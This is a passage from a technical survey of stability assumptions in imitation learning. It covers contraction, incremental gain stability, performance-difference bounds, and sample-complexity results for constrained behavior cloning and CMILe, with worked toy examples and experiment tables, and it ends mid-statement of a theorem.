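The definition, applied to the expert's loop, bounds each gap by $\gamma(E)$, because no single action error exceeds the total $E$. Summing over the run gives $G\le H\,\gamma(E)$, which is linear in the horizon instead of exponential. Tu and colleagues note that this is still too loose, since for stable linear systems $G$ is at most a constant times $E$. The definition doesn't limit how long the effect of a nudge lasts, so the bound has to allow for a gap of $\gamma(E)$ at every step.

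### Contraction

Contraction specifies a rate. A system contracts if, without disturbances, the distance between any two trajectories shrinks by at least a fixed factor $\rho<1$ at every step. The distance need not be the ordinary one. A metric $M(x)$ is a positive definite matrix that assigns a length to each small displacement at $x$, and the condition is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}(x,0)^{\top} M\big(F(x,0)\big)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}(x,0)\ \preceq\ \rho^2 M(x)\quad\text{for all }x.$$

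The left side gives the squared length of a displacement after one step, and the right side gives $\rho^2$ times its squared length before.

An example from Tu and colleagues shows why the choice of metric matters. The system $F(x,v)=\log(1+x^2)+v$ has a slope of 1 at $x=1$, so two neighboring states there come no closer in ordinary distance. But they move to about 0.69, where lengths are shorter under the metric $M(x)=2/(1+e^{-|x|})$, so their distance in that metric falls by 4.5%.

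A disturbance at one step adds to the distance in proportion to its size, and each later step shrinks that contribution by $\rho$. The contributions of one disturbance form the series $1+\rho+\rho^2+\dots=1/(1-\rho)$. Provided the metric's lengths stay within fixed multiples of ordinary ones, it follows that

$$G\ \le\ \frac{K}{1-\rho}\,E ,$$

where $K$ depends on the metric and on how strongly a disturbance moves the state. The horizon no longer appears, except through $E$ itself.

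### Incremental gain stability

Some stable systems converge more slowly than any geometric rate. Tu and colleagues introduced incremental gain stability (IGS) to cover them along with contracting systems. With $d_t=x_t-y_t$, it requires

$$\sum_{t}\min\{\|d_t\|,\|d_t\|^{a}\}\ \le\ \zeta\,\|d_1\|^{\alpha_0}+\Gamma\sum_{t}\|v_t\|$$

for every horizon, with constants $\zeta$, $\alpha_0$ and $\Gamma$ and an exponent $a\ge1$. (The full definition has a second exponent for large disturbances, which Tu and colleagues set to 1 in their main results.) The exponent $a$ affects how much small gaps count. A gap of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the left side if $a=1$, but only 0.001 if $a=3$. A system with a large $a$ can therefore satisfy the inequality even if small gaps persist for a long time.

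To get a bound on $G$ for the expert's loop, note that $d_1=0$ and that the disturbances sum to $E$. Steps with a gap above 1 contribute at most $\Gamma E$ to $G$. There are at most $H$ other steps, and for those Hölder's inequality gives

$$\sum\|d_t\|\ \le\ H^{1-1/a}\Big(\sum\|d_t\|^{a}\Big)^{1/a}\ \le\ H^{1-1/a}(\Gamma E)^{1/a}.$$

Adding the two parts,

$$G\ \le\ H^{1-1/a}(\Gamma E)^{1/a}+\Gamma E .$$

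For $a=1$ the factor $H^{1-1/a}$ equals 1, as with contraction. As $a$ grows, it approaches $H$.

Since $E$ is a sum over the run, it usually grows with the horizon too. If the learner's action error is $\delta$ at every step, then $E=H\delta$ and the first term becomes $H(\Gamma\delta)^{1/a}$. The average gap per step is then at most of order $\delta^{1/a}$, regardless of the horizon. To halve this bound, the learner has to halve its action error if $a=1$ but reduce it sixteenfold if $a=4$. When convergence is slow, the learner therefore needs a smaller action error to reach a given accuracy, so the number of demonstrations in Tu and colleagues' bounds rises with $a$.

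Checking the definition directly would mean examining every pair of trajectories. A Lyapunov function reduces this to a condition on single steps. Suppose a nonnegative function $V(x,y)$ lies between two positive multiples of $\|x-y\|^{\alpha_0}$, with $1\le\alpha_0\le a$, and for all $x$, $y$ and $v$ satisfies

$$V\big(F(x,v),F(y,0)\big)-V(x,y)\ \le\ -\lambda\min\{\|x-y\|,\|x-y\|^{a}\}+\nu\|v\|$$

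with positive constants $\lambda$ and $\nu$. Summing over a run cancels all the values of $V$ except the first and the last, which leaves

$$V(x_{H+1},y_{H+1})+\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{H}\min\{\|d_t\|,\|d_t\|^{a}\}\ \le\ V(x_1,y_1)+\nu\sum_{t=1}^{H}\|v_t\| .$$

The first term on the left covers the final gap, and the whole inequality is the IGS condition up to constants.

### A pull that weakens near the target

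Tu and colleagues use a one-dimensional family of systems to show how $a$ can vary:

$$x_{t+1}=(1-\eta\,w_t)\,x_t+\eta\,v_t ,\qquad w_t=\frac{|x_t|^p}{1+|x_t|^p},\qquad p>0 .$$

When $x$ is far from zero, $w_t$ is close to 1 and the system behaves like a stable linear one. Near zero, each step moves $x$ toward the origin by only about $\eta|x|^{1+p}$. With $p=3$ and $x=0.1$, that is about $0.0001\,\eta$ per step.

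The Lyapunov function here is $V(x,y)=|x-y|$. If $\eta<4/(5+p)$, two undisturbed trajectories never overshoot each other, so the difference in their pulls brings them closer by at least $\eta\,2^{-(2+p)}\min\{|x-y|,|x-y|^{1+p}\}$ at each step. A disturbance $v$ can push them apart by at most $\eta|v|$, so the single-step condition holds with $a=1+p$.

The table below takes $\eta=0.3$. The row for $p=0$ is the linear system that the family approaches as $p$ shrinks.

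| $p$ | $a$ | Steps to halve a deviation of 0.1 | Eventual deviation under a constant disturbance of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 2 | 35 | 0.032 |
| 2 | 3 | about 500 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 4 | about 7,800 | 0.18 |

The last column closely follows $\delta^{1/a}$ with $\delta=0.001$. A steady action error can therefore produce a deviation that large, so the dependence on $\delta$ in the IGS bound is not an artifact of the proof.

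Tu and colleagues tested a ten-dimensional version in which the expert's actions cancel a random neural network, so that the remaining dynamics belong to this family. They trained behavior cloning on 250 demonstrations of 100 steps each. The median distance between the learner's and the expert's final states rose from 0.335 at $p=1$ to 2.067 at $p=5$.

### Exponential incremental stability

Simchowitz and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues mostly work with a stronger property, exponential incremental stability. For any two trajectories $x_t$ and $x'_t$ with inputs $v_t$ and $v'_t$, it requires

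$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\|\ \le\ C\rho^{t}\|x_1-x'_1\|+\sum_{k=1}^{t}C\rho^{\,t-k}\|v_k-v'_k\| ,$$

with $C\ge1$ and $0<\rho<1$. The constant $C$ allows a gap to widen at first, but after that its bound shrinks by the factor $\rho$ at each step. Summing the geometric series gives $G\le\frac{C}{1-\rho}E$. The toy car under the expert has $C=1$ and $\rho=0.5$, so a constant error of 0.01 causes a deviation of at most 0.02 meters, which is exactly where the first learner ended up.

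| Assumption on the expert's loop | Bound on the summed gap $G$, up to constants |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz dynamics and expert | $(L_fL_\pi)^H E$ |
| Incremental input-to-state stability | $H\,\gamma(E)$ |
| Incremental gain stability with exponent $a$ | $H^{1-1/a}\max\{E^{1/a},E\}$ |
| Contraction or exponential incremental stability | $E$ |

All four bounds are in terms of $E$, the action error at the states the learner visits, so none of them is yet a guarantee for behavior cloning.

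### Three separate properties

Each definition applies to a system with an input, and an imitation problem contains three such systems. The dynamics $f$ may be stable on their own, which is called open-loop stability. The expert may stabilize them, making $f^{\pi^\star}$ stable, and so may the learner, making $f^{\hat\pi}$ stable.

The toy car is not stable on its own, because without steering, a one-centimeter push leaves it one centimeter off forever. The expert stabilizes it, and so does the learner with $k=-0.5$, but the learner with $k=0.1$ does not.

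Now suppose the road slopes toward the center of the lane, so that $x_{t+1}=0.9\,x_t+u_t$ and the car drifts back by itself. An expert who steers by $-0.4x$ speeds up the return, halving any deviation at each step. But a learner that steers by $0.2x$ multiplies deviations by 1.1 at each step, which makes the system unstable even though it is stable both without steering and with the expert.

Whether dynamics are stable on their own can depend on what the learner controls. Zhang and colleagues point out that many robot policies output a desired position, which a fast low-level controller tracks. To the learner, that controller is part of the dynamics and makes them stable. The same robot might not be stable if the policy commanded motor torques directly.

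### What a stable learner guarantees

If the learner itself stabilizes the dynamics, the on-expert error bounds the execution error. The proof uses Q-functions from reinforcement learning, where $Q_h(x,u)$ is the total cost from step $h$ to the end of the run if the car is in state $x$, takes action $u$, and then follows the learner's policy.

Consider a run in which the expert drives up to and including step $h$ and the learner drives the rest. Compare it with a run in which the learner takes over one step earlier. Both reach the same state $x_h$, since the expert drives until then in both. They differ first in the action at step $h$, and the learner drives afterwards in both. Their expected costs therefore differ by the expected difference between two values of $Q_h$. Moving the handover from the end of the run to the start, one step at a time, and adding up the differences gives the performance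 difference lemma:

$$R_{\text{cost}}(\hat\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}\Big[Q_h\big(x_h,\hat\pi(x_h)\big)-Q_h\big(x_h,\pi^\star(x_h)\big)\Big].$$

The guarantee for DAgger was based on the opposite handover, from learner to expert, so it relied on the expert's ability to recover. This guarantee relies instead on the learner's ability to recover, and it requires small errors only at the states the expert visits, which behavior cloning achieves.

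Suppose, then, that $f^{\hat\pi}$ is exponentially incrementally stable with constants $C$ and $\rho$, and that $\hat\pi$ is $L$-Lipschitz. Change the action at step $h$ by an amount $r$. The cost at that step changes by at most $r$, because the cost changes no faster than the state and action do. The later states then differ by at most $Cr$, $C\rho r$, $C\rho^2r$ and so on, for a total of at most $Cr/(1-\rho)$. Since the learner's actions change at most $L$ times as much as the states, the later costs change by at most $1+L$ times this total. Altogether,

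$$|\text{change in }Q_h|\ \le\ r+(1+L)\frac{C}{1-\rho}\,r\ \le\ \frac{C(2+L)}{1-\rho}\,r ,$$

where the last step uses $C/(1-\rho)\ge1$. Each $Q_h$ is thus Lipschitz in the action. Inserting this into the performance difference lemma, with $r$ equal to the learner's action error at $x_h$, proves Simchowitz and colleagues' result:

$$R_{\text{cost}}(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \frac{C(2+L)}{1-\rho}\;R_{\text{expert}}(\hat\pi).$$

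For the toy learner with $k=-0.5$, the factor is $2.5/0.5=5$. The learner's on-expert error over 50 steps is 0.5, so the bound on its extra cost is 2.5. If the cost is $|x|+|u|$, the actual extra cost is about 0.98. The factor does not contain $H$, but it can still be large. A learner with $k=-0.01$ corrects only 1% of a deviation per step, which gives a factor of 201, so it barely benefits from being stable on a run of 50 steps.

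### Lipschitz Q-functions as an assumption

One could also assume directly that the Q-functions are well behaved, without using control theory. Swamy and colleagues (2021) take a general approach of this kind, called moment matching. A moment is the average value of some function of the state and action. If the learner's actions at the expert's states match the expert's moments for every function in a class that contains the Q-functions, the execution error is zero by the performance difference lemma. If they match only approximately, the largest mismatch over the class bounds the average error per step.

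Simchowitz and colleagues explain that the choice of class determines how one must measure the on-expert error. If the class contains all $L$-Lipschitz functions, the bound is $L$ times the error measured by distance. If it contains all functions with values between 0 and $B$, the bound is $B$ times the expected number of mistakes, as in the discrete case. Only the first bound is useful for continuous actions, because the learner cannot match the expert's actions exactly.

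*A Test-Function Approach to Incremental Stability* (2025) shows that incremental input-to-state stability is equivalent to the regularity of value functions when an adversary chooses the reward, so requiring Lipschitz Q-functions is no weaker than requiring stability. Intuitively, if a small nudge can drive two trajectories far apart, an adversary can choose a reward that depends on the distance between them, and the value then changes sharply with the nudge.

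The Q-functions in the lemma also depend on the learned policy. Assuming they are Lipschitz for every policy the algorithm might return means assuming it never returns a destabilizing one. Simchowitz and colleagues consider this assumption too strong because it fails on problems that look harmless. Open-loop stability guarantees Lipschitz Q-functions only for the policy that always outputs zero, which generally doesn't imitate the expert.

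### Why a stable expert is not enough

A learner can fail to damp disturbances even if it is almost the same as an expert that does. Tu and colleagues give a simple example. The dynamics double two coordinates of the state at every step before adding the action. The expert's action cancels the doubling exactly, so the expert reaches zero in one step, which is as stable as an expert can be.

With $n$ demonstrations, each run starts on the first coordinate axis with probability $1-1/n$ and on the second with probability $1/n$. For large $n$, there is a 37% chance that every demonstration starts on the first axis. Behavior cloning can then fit the data perfectly with a policy that corrects the first coordinate and ignores the second. With 1,000 demonstrations, this policy's on-expert error is only 0.002. But if a run starts on the second axis, the state doubles at every step and is about a million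 times its original size after 20 steps.

How large the error is in this example depends on whether the measure is capped. Only one run in $n$ goes wrong, so if the cost per step is at most 1, the expected extra cost is at most $H/n$. Tu and colleagues' measure grows exponentially because it doesn't cap the action error. Simchowitz and colleagues cap the cost, so they need an example in which errors grow on a substantial share of runs.

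The expert's stability bound holds throughout. Zhang and colleagues note that when the learner destabilizes the system, the disturbances to the expert's loop grow exponentially. In the toy car with $k=0.1$, the action error is 0.01 at the center of the lane but about 7 at the car's position after 50 steps.

The missing premise is a limit on how fast the learner's action error grows away from the expert's states. Suppose $\Delta$ is Lipschitz with constant $L_\Delta$. Then $E\le R_{\text{expert}}+L_\Delta G$ for each pair of runs, with $R_{\text{expert}}$ here standing for the error on that particular expert run. The expert's stability gives $G\le\frac{C}{1-\rho}E$. Combining the two yields

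$$G\ \le\ \frac{C}{1-\rho-C L_\Delta}\;R_{\text{expert}}\qquad\text{if }\ C L_\Delta<1-\rho .$$

For the toy car, $L_\Delta=|k+0.5|$ and the condition becomes $-1<k<0$. It admits the learner with $k=-0.5$ and excludes the learners with $k=0$ and $k=0.1$. So the learner has to copy the expert's reactions to deviations as well as the expert's actions. An earlier method by Pfrommer and colleagues (2022) does this using derivatives of the expert's action with respect to the state. Zhang and colleagues regard needing these derivatives as a very strong requirement.

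Choosing the learner more carefully does not always solve the problem when the dynamics are unknown. Simchowitz and colleagues construct two linear systems, each stable on its own and under its own expert, but either expert would destabilize the other's system.

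## How many demonstrations suffice when the learned policy must be stable

Tu and colleagues prove how many demonstrations suffice when the dynamics are known and the learner uses them to reject any policy that fails a stability test. If the expert's closed loop contracts, the number does not depend on the horizon $H$. If the loop converges more slowly, the number grows polynomially with $H$, and the IGS exponent $a$ determines the power.

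The bound is on $E$, the learner's action error summed over all $H$ steps of its own run. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ applies to the average of $E$ over starting states. With $H=100$, a tolerance of 0.1 therefore allows an average error of 0.001 per step.

### What the theorem assumes

The learner has to know the dynamics $f$ and how stable the expert is, because training requires the learned policy to have the expert's stability exponent $a$ and constants $\zeta$ and $\Gamma$.

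The policy class $\Pi$ contains the expert. Tu and colleagues note that one could relax this assumption by comparing the learner with the best stable policy in the class. A typical class consists of neural networks with smooth activation functions and $q$ weights of bounded size. The difference between any two policies in the class is Lipschitz with constant $L_\Delta$.

The last assumption is that the system stays at $x=0$ when the action is zero, every policy in the class outputs zero there, and every run starts within a fixed distance of this resting state. This excludes the learners in the toy car example, which all steer by 0.01 in the center of the lane.

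The horizon-free result depends on the assumption that all the candidate policies agree at the resting state. The expert's runs approach that state, so the action errors fade and their sum can stay bounded on a long run. If the candidates could disagree at rest, the sum would grow in proportion to $H$, and the same proof would require on the order of $qH^2/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations, even for a contracting system.

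### Fitting under a constraint

The average loss on the training data is called the empirical risk. Constrained empirical risk minimization searches for the lowest empirical risk among the policies that pass the stability test:

$$\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big\|\pi(x^i_t)-u^i_t\big\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad f^{\pi}\ \text{is IGS with the expert's constants.}$$

The expert's policy satisfies the constraint and has zero loss on the expert's recordings, so the minimum loss is zero. The learned policy therefore reproduces every recorded action exactly, and its closed loop is stable with the same constants as the expert's.

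### From the expert's states to the learner's

The proof has three steps. The first deals with the on-expert error, the policy's error on new expert runs, because a policy that fits the recordings perfectly can still make mistakes there. A uniform convergence bound limits the difference between average training loss and expected loss for all policies in the class at once, which is necessary because the algorithm chooses its policy after seeing the data.

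An average over $n$ independent runs typically fluctuates by about $1/\sqrt n$ times the largest loss a run can have, and covering a class with $q$ parameters multiplies this by about $\sqrt q$. The loss on one run is at most of order $H^{1-1/a}$. This is because IGS limits the expert's summed distance from the resting state to that order, and the action error at each state is at most $L_\Delta$ times the distance. With probability at least $1-e^{-q}$, therefore,

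$$R_{\text{expert}}(\hat\pi)\ \lesssim\ H^{1-1/a}\sqrt{q/n}.$$

The second step uses the learner's stability. At any state $x$ the expert's action equals the learner's action minus $\Delta(x)$, so the expert's run is a run of the *learner's* loop with the disturbance $-\Delta(x^\star_t)$ at each step. These disturbances are errors at the expert's states, which the first step bounded, whereas they were errors at the learner's states when the learner disturbed the expert's loop. Since the learner's loop is IGS, the summed gap $G$ between the two runs is at most of order $H^{1-1/a}R^{1/a}$, where $R\le1$ is the summed action error on the expert's run.

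Finally, $E\le R+L_\Delta G$, as before. Averaging over starting states preserves the bound, because the function $R^{1/a}$ is concave. Putting the steps together gives

$$\mathbb{E}[E]\ \lesssim\ H^{1-1/a}\Big(H^{1-1/a}\sqrt{q/n}\Big)^{1/a}=H^{1-1/a^2}\Big(\frac qn\Big)^{1/(2a)} .$$

Setting the right side equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $n$ gives the number of demonstrations that suffice, up to constants:

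$$n\ \gtrsim\ q\,H^{2a(1-1/a^2)}\,\varepsilon^{-2a}.$$

### What the formula requires

The table evaluates this expression for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $H=100$ with all constants set to 1.

| $a$ | Power of $H$ | Demonstrations needed | Doubling $H$ multiplies this by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $100\,q$ | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.73 | about $7{,}400\,q$ | 1.7 |
| 1.5 | 1.67 | about 2.2 million $q$ | 3.2 |
| 2 | 3 | $10^{10}\,q$ | 8 |

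The growth is slower than linear in $H$ when $2a-2/a<1$, or $a<(1+\sqrt{17})/4\approx1.28$. Few slowly converging systems meet this condition. In the family whose pull weakens near the target, $a=1+p$, so $p$ must be below 0.28. For such $p$ and $\eta=0.3$, a deviation of 0.1 halves within 7 steps, only slightly slower than in the linear system.

Still, Tu and colleagues describe this as the first class of imitation problems with a bound sublinear in the horizon. Their analysis also doesn't require the loss to be convex in the policy's parameters. DAgger's linear guarantee requires strong convexity, which the loss generally lacks when the policy is a neural network.

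The constants can affect the required number of demonstrations $n$ more than the horizon does. For a contracting loop, both $\zeta$ and $\Gamma$ are proportional to $1/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the fraction of a deviation that remains after one step, and $n$ is proportional to $\zeta^2\Gamma^2$. All else equal, imitating an expert that removes 10% of a deviation per step takes 625 times as many demonstrations as imitating one that removes half.

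These are upper bounds, and Tu and colleagues prove no matching lower bound for constrained learners, so the true requirement could be much smaller. The $1/\sqrt n$ rate in the first step is conservative for a learner that fits its data perfectly. With discrete actions and a finite policy class, the elimination argument gives a rate of $1/n$.

### The same fit without the constraint

The system that doubles two coordinates at every step shows what the constraint contributes. In matrix form it is

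$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+u_t,\qquad A=\mathrm{diag}(2,2,0,\dots,0),\qquad \pi^\star(x)=-Ax .$$

The candidates are linear policies $\pi(x)=Kx$ whose matrix $K$ has Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) no larger than the expert's. The system, the expert and this class satisfy all the assumptions above. As before, a run starts at $e_2$, the unit vector along the second axis, with probability $1/n$, and otherwise at $e_1$.

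When every demonstration misses $e_2$, the learner can end up with the matrix $\hat K$ that has $-2$ in its first diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere. Other matrices fit the demonstrations equally well, but gradient descent from zero weights would find exactly this one, because the gradient for the second column is zero on every demonstration.

From $e_2$ the learner's state after $t$ steps is $2^te_2$, and its action error there is $2\cdot2^t$. Since a new run starts at $e_2$ with probability $1/n$, the expected loss is at least

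$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{H}2\cdot2^{t}=\frac{4(2^H-1)}{n}.$$

(This sum leaves out the starting state. Tu and colleagues' definition of the loss counts $H$ steps from the starting state, which halves the result.) With 1,000 demonstrations, the expected loss is about 4,200 for 20 steps and 4.4 billion for 40 steps.

The constraint rules out $\hat K$ because the learner is given $A$ and can calculate that the second coordinate would keep doubling. Suppose the constraint requires each step to at least halve any deviation, and the learner's correction acts only along the second axis. A run from $e_2$ then accumulates a total action error of at most 1, however long it lasts, which adds at most $1/n$ to the expected loss. The learner therefore avoids the doubling even though it still has no data about the second axis.

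Having the expert label the learner's own runs would not remove the need for the constraint in this example. A run that starts on the first axis stays on it under $\hat K$, so the learner would never reach the states where it needs correction. More demonstrations would help if the starting distribution were fixed. If $e_2$ has probability 0.001, 10,000 demonstrations almost certainly include it. But the guarantee has to hold for every starting distribution, including one with an even rarer direction.

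### Collecting data with the learner: CMILe

Tu and colleagues also analyze an interactive algorithm, Constrained Mixing Iterative Learning (CMILe). It splits the $n$ runs equally over $N$ rounds and gradually shifts control from the expert to the learner.

1. The current policy $\pi_k$ drives $n/N$ runs, and the expert labels every state. In the first round, $\pi_0$ is the expert itself.
2. The algorithm fits a new policy $\hat\pi_k$ to these labels by constrained empirical risk minimization.
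3. The next driver is the weighted average $\pi_{k+1}=(1-\alpha)\pi_k+\alpha\hat\pi_k$, which has to satisfy the IGS constraint.
4. In the last round, the algorithm subtracts the expert's remaining share of the average, $(1-\alpha)^N$, and rescales the rest. The final policy can then drive without the expert.

With $\alpha=0.15$ and 25 rounds, the expert's remaining share is 1.7%. Until the last round, the expert has to supply an action at every step so that the average can be computed.

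The fit in step 2 has one more constraint, called a trust region. The summed difference between the actions of $\hat\pi_k$ and $\pi_k$, averaged over the runs just collected, may not exceed a small number $c_k$. The new driver therefore behaves almost like the old one on those runs. Because its loop is also IGS, it visits nearly the same states, so the errors measured in one round are still informative in the next.

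For the final policy to have a summed action error of at most $\varepsilon$, the analysis requires, up to constants and logarithms,

$$n\ \gtrsim\ q\,H^{2a^2+1-3/a}\,\varepsilon^{-2a^2}.$$

For $a=1$ this is again $q/\varepsilon^2$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $H=100$, it is about $440{,}000\,q$ at $a=1.2$ and $10^{23}q$ at $a=2$, far more than for behavior cloning. The bound is sublinear in $H$ only for $a$ below about 1.144. (The 2022 conference version by Tu and colleagues has a slightly different exponent, with a limit of 1.175.)

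The bound for the interactive algorithm is therefore worse, although interaction should help. One reason is that the proof doesn't account for new labels correcting earlier mistakes. It uses only the fact that each new fit $\hat\pi_k$ copies the expert at least as well as $\pi_k$ does, up to sampling error, so its bound on the loss can only rise from round to round. Each round also has only $n/N$ runs, which makes the sampling error $\sqrt N$ times larger. For $a>1$, the number of rounds has to grow with the horizon. Removing the expert's share at the end then requires another stability argument, which raises the error to the power $1/a$ a second time. Tu and colleagues do not prove that interaction helps and leave this to future work.

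### A system with adjustable stability

The ten-dimensional system with the random neural network lets one vary $p$, and with it $a=1+p$, without changing anything else. Tu and colleagues tested behavior cloning, CMILe and DAgger on it. Each algorithm used 250 trajectories, which CMILe and DAgger collected in 25 rounds of ten. The constrained versions of all three penalized violations of the IGS condition instead of enforcing it as a hard constraint. The table gives the median distance between the learner's and the expert's final states over 50 repetitions.

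| $p$ | Behavior cloning | With penalty | CMILe | With penalty | DAgger | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.335 | 0.149 | 0.199 | 0.167 | 0.318 | 0.195 |
| 2 | 0.782 | 0.454 | 0.692 | 0.510 | 0.624 | 0.419 |
| 3 | 1.128 | 0.829 | 1.099 | 0.852 | 0.764 | 0.654 |
| 4 | 1.737 | 1.220 | 1.412 | 1.041 | 0.924 | 0.834 |
| 5 | 2.067 | 1.899 | 1.535 | 1.236 | 0.948 | 0.992 |

In every column, less stable experts are harder to imitate. The penalty usually helps, but for behavior cloning its benefit shrinks from 56% at $p=1$ to 8% at $p=5$, where the ranges across repetitions overlap. For DAgger at $p=5$, the penalty makes results slightly worse.

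Both interactive algorithms end closer to the expert than behavior cloning does at every $p$. The theorems instead bound the action error during the run. Without the penalty, this error rises from 13.2 to 89.7 for behavior cloning as $p$ goes from 1 to 5, from 19.2 to 34.1 for CMILe, and from 4.7 to 5.8 for DAgger. DAgger has a lower error than behavior cloning at every $p$, but CMILe does only at $p=4$ and $p=5$. One likely reason is that CMILe fits each policy only to the latest ten runs, while DAgger uses all the runs so far.

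Tu and colleagues consider their theorems predictive because the error generally rises with $p$. This supports the role of $a$ but not the exponents in the formulas, because the experiments varied neither the number of demonstrations nor the horizon. The experiments are also far outside the range in which the theorem applies. The policy network has at least 1,280 weights, and at $p=1$ the formula requires $10^{10}$ demonstrations per weight for a tolerance of 0.1.

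### Enforcing the constraint

For a simple controller, the stability constraint can be a pair of inequalities. *Safe Output-Regulation Flows for Constrained Optimization via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) considers a servo motor whose learned controller has three parameters. Two of them, $k_p$ and $k_d$, determine how fast deviations decay. All deviations decay at least as fast as $e^{-\sigma t}$ if $k_d\ge2\sigma$ and $k_p\ge\sigma k_d-\sigma^2$. One of the training methods tested satisfies both inequalities throughout training, so the controller is stable even if training stops early.

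A neural network has no such short list of inequalities to check, because the Lyapunov condition for IGS must hold at every state in the region where the system will operate, and the demonstrations cover only a few of those states. If a Lyapunov function for the expert is already known, the learner can check the condition along the training trajectories, but this only approximates the full condition. Otherwise, the learner has to estimate a Lyapunov function from data or search for one together with the policy, which can take a lot of computation. Robust control offers other ways to certify a learned controller.

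Tu and colleagues dropped the stability constraint from their standard implementation and approximated the trust region by starting each round's training from the previous weights and using a small learning rate. They dropped the constraint because policies trained on enough data seem to be stable without it. Their evidence comes from a separate experiment on a linear system with ten state variables and four inputs, which was strongly unstable without control. Because the system was linear, they could compute a Lyapunov function from the expert's solution. Adding the constraint to CMILe made a small difference, and only when the expert was close to unstable and data were scarce.

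We can infer little about behavior cloning from that result. On the same system, unconstrained behavior cloning had a median final error of 504 after 200 demonstrations, even with the most stable of the three experts. Tu and colleagues' best guarantee is for constrained behavior cloning, but they report no constrained version for comparison.

### Sideways walking

The robot experiment also ran without the constraint. It simulated the Unitree Laikago, a four-legged robot with three motors per leg. The robot had to walk sideways at a constant speed for 1,000 steps while random forces pushed it. A higher speed makes the expert's loop less stable. The expert plans the forces that the feet apply to the ground by repeatedly solving an optimization problem with a simplified model of the body. The learner had to reproduce these forces, given as 12 numbers, from 14 measurements.

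CMILe used 12 rounds with one to five runs each, and behavior cloning received the same total of 12 to 60 runs. At lower speeds, all the learners stayed closer to the expert's path and walked longer before they began to fall. More demonstrations reduced the action error of behavior cloning at 0.2 meters per second, but not at 0.3 or 0.4. A variant of CMILe that trains on the accumulated data from all rounds never fell at 0.2 or 0.3 meters per second.

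This agrees with the predicted trend, but the setup violates several of the theorem's assumptions. The learned loop had no stability constraint, and the networks used non-smooth activation functions. The learner also did not receive the body's velocity, which the expert uses, because a legged robot cannot measure it directly. The expert's policy was therefore probably outside the learner's policy class, which alone could explain why more demonstrations stopped helping.

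### Whether stability emerges on its own

More recent measurements suggest that policies that imitate well are not necessarily stable. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tested diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from a random input, on three collections of simulated manipulation tasks. After small perturbations, the policies rarely brought the robot back toward its original course. In one setting, 3 to 88 test points per task were clearly stable and hundreds were not. The paper concludes that closed-loop stability is unlikely to emerge reliably from imitation alone and suggests training on perturbed states with corrective actions. Tu and colleagues' remark concerned experts with a known degree of stability, so the two don't strictly contradict each other. But the constraint still seems necessary for manipulation, which is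 one of the main uses of imitation learning.

Some methods encourage stability without requiring proof of it at every state. *Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) models how the difference between the robot's current state and the states in the dataset changes over time, and trains the policy so that this difference shrinks. It derives one version of this condition for known dynamics and another that needs no model.

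Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *TaSIL*, rely on the expert's own stability instead of constraining the learned loop. They call Tu and colleagues' constraint appealing in concept but difficult to enforce. If the learner copies the expert closely enough everywhere in a narrow tube around the expert's path, it stays in the tube. Recordings from the path don't determine what the learner does elsewhere in the tube, so the training loss also compares derivatives of the learner's and expert's policies along the path.

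How many derivatives the learner has to match depends on the function $\gamma$ that bounds the expert's response to disturbances. If $\gamma$ falls to zero faster than linearly, ordinary behavior cloning suffices. But even the toy car fails this condition, because a nudge to the steering moves the car by the same amount at the next step, so $\gamma(v)\ge v$. For such systems, the guarantee requires the learner to match derivatives. In return, the bound on the training objective's expected value falls roughly as $1/n$, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ in the first step of Tu and colleagues' proof. When the expert cannot supply derivatives, Pfrommer and colleagues estimate them from differences between its actions at neighboring states, which requires asking the expert what it would do at states it never visited.

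## Why stable systems can still need exponentially many demonstrations

The guarantees in the previous section need information beyond recordings, such as knowledge of the dynamics or further answers from the expert. With recordings alone, a learner can still need exponentially many demonstrations, even if the system is stable. Stability does make up for the missing information in some cases. On the road that slopes toward the center of the lane, a learner that doesn't know how to react to a deviation can stop steering, and the car drifts back.

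Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations a smooth policy needs can grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the system is stable both without control and under the expert's control. In the systems they construct, once a smooth policy copies the expert's actions at the recorded states, doing nothing at the other states is no longer safe, and no other smooth response is safe for every system that fits the data.

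### What the result assumes

The learner does not know the dynamics $f$. It knows only a family of system-expert pairs, one of which produced the demonstrations. Every system in the family is exponentially incrementally stable, both on its own and under its own expert. The systems are also easy to control, since a single action of moderate size can take the state from any point to any other.

The expert is deterministic, so the demonstrations contain no noise. Both its policy and the dynamics are Lipschitz and smooth, so the expert's actions never change abruptly.

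The learned policy must be simple, meaning that its action distribution depends only on the current state, its average action is $L$-Lipschitz, and the second derivatives of that average are at most $M$. The policy may add random noise, but the noise must have the same distribution in every state. A network with smooth activation functions and one fixed output per state is simple, and adding Gaussian noise of constant size keeps it simple.

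The expert's demonstrations stay in a thin slice of the state space, much as the toy car's demonstrations never leave the center of the lane, so they contain no information about how the expert would correct a deviation out of the slice. Even infinitely long recordings would not provide that information.

The result holds however the algorithm uses the recordings, as long as it does not interact with the system again. It covers behavior cloning, methods that infer a cost function from the demonstrations, and offline reinforcement learning, even when it is given the true cost. Zhang and colleagues therefore change how the learner executes its actions, rather than the learning procedure.

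### Exponential growth up to a cap

Let $r_n=n^{-s/k}$ for whole numbers $k\ge1$ and $s\ge2$. This is the typical error when learning a function of $k$ variables from $n$ exact samples, where a larger $s$ means a smoother function. For each $k$ and $s$, Theorem 1 gives a family with $k+2$ state variables and a single cost function such that the following holds for all $n$ and all $H\ge2$.

First, copying the expert on its own states is easy. Some algorithm that returns simple policies achieves, for every pair in the family,

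$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{expert}}(\hat\pi)\big]\ \le\ C_1\,r_n .$$

Second, for every algorithm that returns simple policies there is a pair on which

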